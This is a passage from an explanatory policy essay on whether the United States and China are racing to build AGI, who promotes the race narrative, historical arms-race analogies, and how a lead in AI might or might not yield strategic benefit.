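In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Mateusz recounts a journalist's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China's government wanted AGI as a way to gain a decisive advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for such evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments support the view that it is racing to build AGI.

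China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but that wording doesn't suggest urgency. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would require.

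On the Brookings podcast, the technology expert Kyle Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders take AI very seriously as an economic tool. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing along "other axes of progress". Even writers who warned in the Daily Caller that China could win think it is trying to spread AI cheaply rather than build the best.

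Other evidence suggests more ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said they want to build AGI. The *Compete* page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) summarises a December 2025 report, which finds that China is putting AI into robots and drones partly as a path to AGI. R. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest on the podcast, thinks both countries use the idea of a race to justify policies, but says it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

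China's priorities may also reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer chips and less money. If they had more of both, they might choose differently.

So there is little sign of a secret Chinese crash programme, and American policy is probably mistaken if it assumes there is one. But Chinese companies don't need one to stay close. In the passage the Lowy Institute quotes, Dan Wang expects them to be well placed to follow if American laboratories achieve superintelligence.

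### Who promotes the race, and why

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

Many of the people who promoted the idea stood to gain from it:

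| Who | What they said or did | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta | Told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | Ran a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 headed "America Must Win the AI War" | Military contracts, including one worth $249 million in 2022 |
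| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Funded a campaign claiming that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Fewer duties for the companies it invests in |
| OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI strategy | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy | Returns for the hedge fund he then started, which invests in chips, energy and data centres |

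Having something to gain doesn't make any of them wrong. Zuckerberg may sincerely fear Chinese competition, and anyone who believed Aschenbrenner's forecast would naturally invest accordingly. Two months after his advertisement, Wang co-wrote the warning about sabotage in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which is hard to explain if he only wanted to sell more software to the Pentagon.

A bigger problem with talk of a race is that people use it to support opposite policies. Amodei says the United States must keep chips from China in order to win, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both political parties also use such talk. Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's success AI's "Sputnik moment".

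Transformer discloses interests of its own. Its main funder has also paid for work at CSET and RAND, and has close links with Anthropic. The article is based largely on a paper its author is writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and the paper shouldn't count as independent evidence about China.

### Does racing create the rival it fears?

A country that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to start. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a win that the investor Kai-Fu Lee has called China's Sputnik moment. China's AI plan came a year later, and it then alarmed the Americans.

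In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares today's fears with a mistake from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it kept building more missiles. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the American advantage. The crisis that followed was probably the closest the two countries came to nuclear war.

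In AI, the evidence of provocation is mostly anecdotal so far. When the United States published its AI strategy, the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the strategy's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, gives a stronger reason for China to react. It argues that Beijing will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, but not if Chinese AI stays almost as good. A lead that keeps growing would therefore be much more provocative than a small, steady one.

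Restraint doesn't always bring restraint in return. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned these weapons but had no inspections. It then secretly expanded its own programme, which continued for about two decades. This doesn't show that Nixon was wrong, because the United States had other ways to deter an attack and gave up little. But it counts against holding back in AI and simply trusting a rival to do the same.

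### How would a lead become a benefit?

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn, examines what a country would do with better AI. The country can waste its lead at any of three stages. It must put the AI to use, that use must give it an advantage over a competitor, and the advantage must lead to something it wants, such as profit or military victory, while the competitor tries to prevent it.

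Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. Better AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even harmful, depending on the task. For example, if an army can fire 50 missiles a day and its staff can already find 60 targets, an AI that finds 1,000 adds little until the army has more missiles. Lohn expects some decisive advantages, but not many, because enemy countermeasures and shortages of other resources limit the benefits of better AI, and the lead in AI may be small and brief.

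Even a rival with a decisive advantage needs what Lohn calls a "theory of victory", an account of how the advantage would achieve the larger goal. The report describes six kinds, including dominance, denial and cooperation.

Dominance means that the stronger side can impose its will on the weaker one. Seeking it has been the main American approach to AI, for companies as well as the government. Kahl argues in *Foreign Affairs* that neither the United States nor China can achieve it. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, challenges advocates of racing to say what happens after they reach AGI a year or so early. If the winner does nothing with its lead, its rivals catch up, and it has started a race only to gain a year.

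Denial means preventing an adversary from reaching its goals. American export controls are an example, as are efforts to stop foreign companies from copying American technology. A country in second place can also use denial if it controls something the leader needs, as China does with rare earths.

Cooperation looks for arrangements in which both sides gain, such as spreading the supply chain among several countries and sharing the rewards. Neither side has to win the race to benefit. Of these three approaches, only dominance requires a large lead.

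A company needs a theory of victory as much as a country does. The most capable model may still lose money if customers use it only for their hardest work. A company that expects to dominate has to explain what, beyond being first, would stop rivals from copying its model and selling something similar for less.

### Trying to lead without racing

A country can try to lead in AI without racing regardless of the risk. It can fund research, build power stations, protect its laboratories from spies and limit chip exports, and still delay a model that fails a safety test. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage over China doesn't have to include a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue only against making speed the main priority in AI development.

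Several of the objections apply only to reckless racing. A careful leader doesn't shorten safety research, ignore failed tests or hide its work from the public to save a few months. This care also lowers its risk of losing control of AI, though not to zero.

Developing AI carefully would not remove the danger of war, because a rival that fears domination will still worry about the size of the lead. Superintelligence would also concentrate power in a few hands, even if its developers took 20 years to build it. Both objections count against a very large lead but have little force against a lead of a few months.

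Most of the arguments for victory also support only trying to lead. Prasad and Welch want a stronger economy and a deterrent, neither of which requires recklessness. The companies' argument about shaping safety practice requires only a place near the front. Only the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else could justify racing whatever the risk, and people who believe this have the most reason to worry about Katzke and Futerman's three dangers.

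A rival may find it hard to tell whether the leader's laboratories are careful. An American policy of buying more chips and denying them to China looks much the same from Beijing either way. Aschenbrenner's safety argument suggests one way to show the difference. If the purpose of a lead is to leave time for safety, the leader should be willing to use some of that lead for safety work. A government could announce in advance which test results would make its developers stop and for how long, and let outside evaluators confirm that they did.
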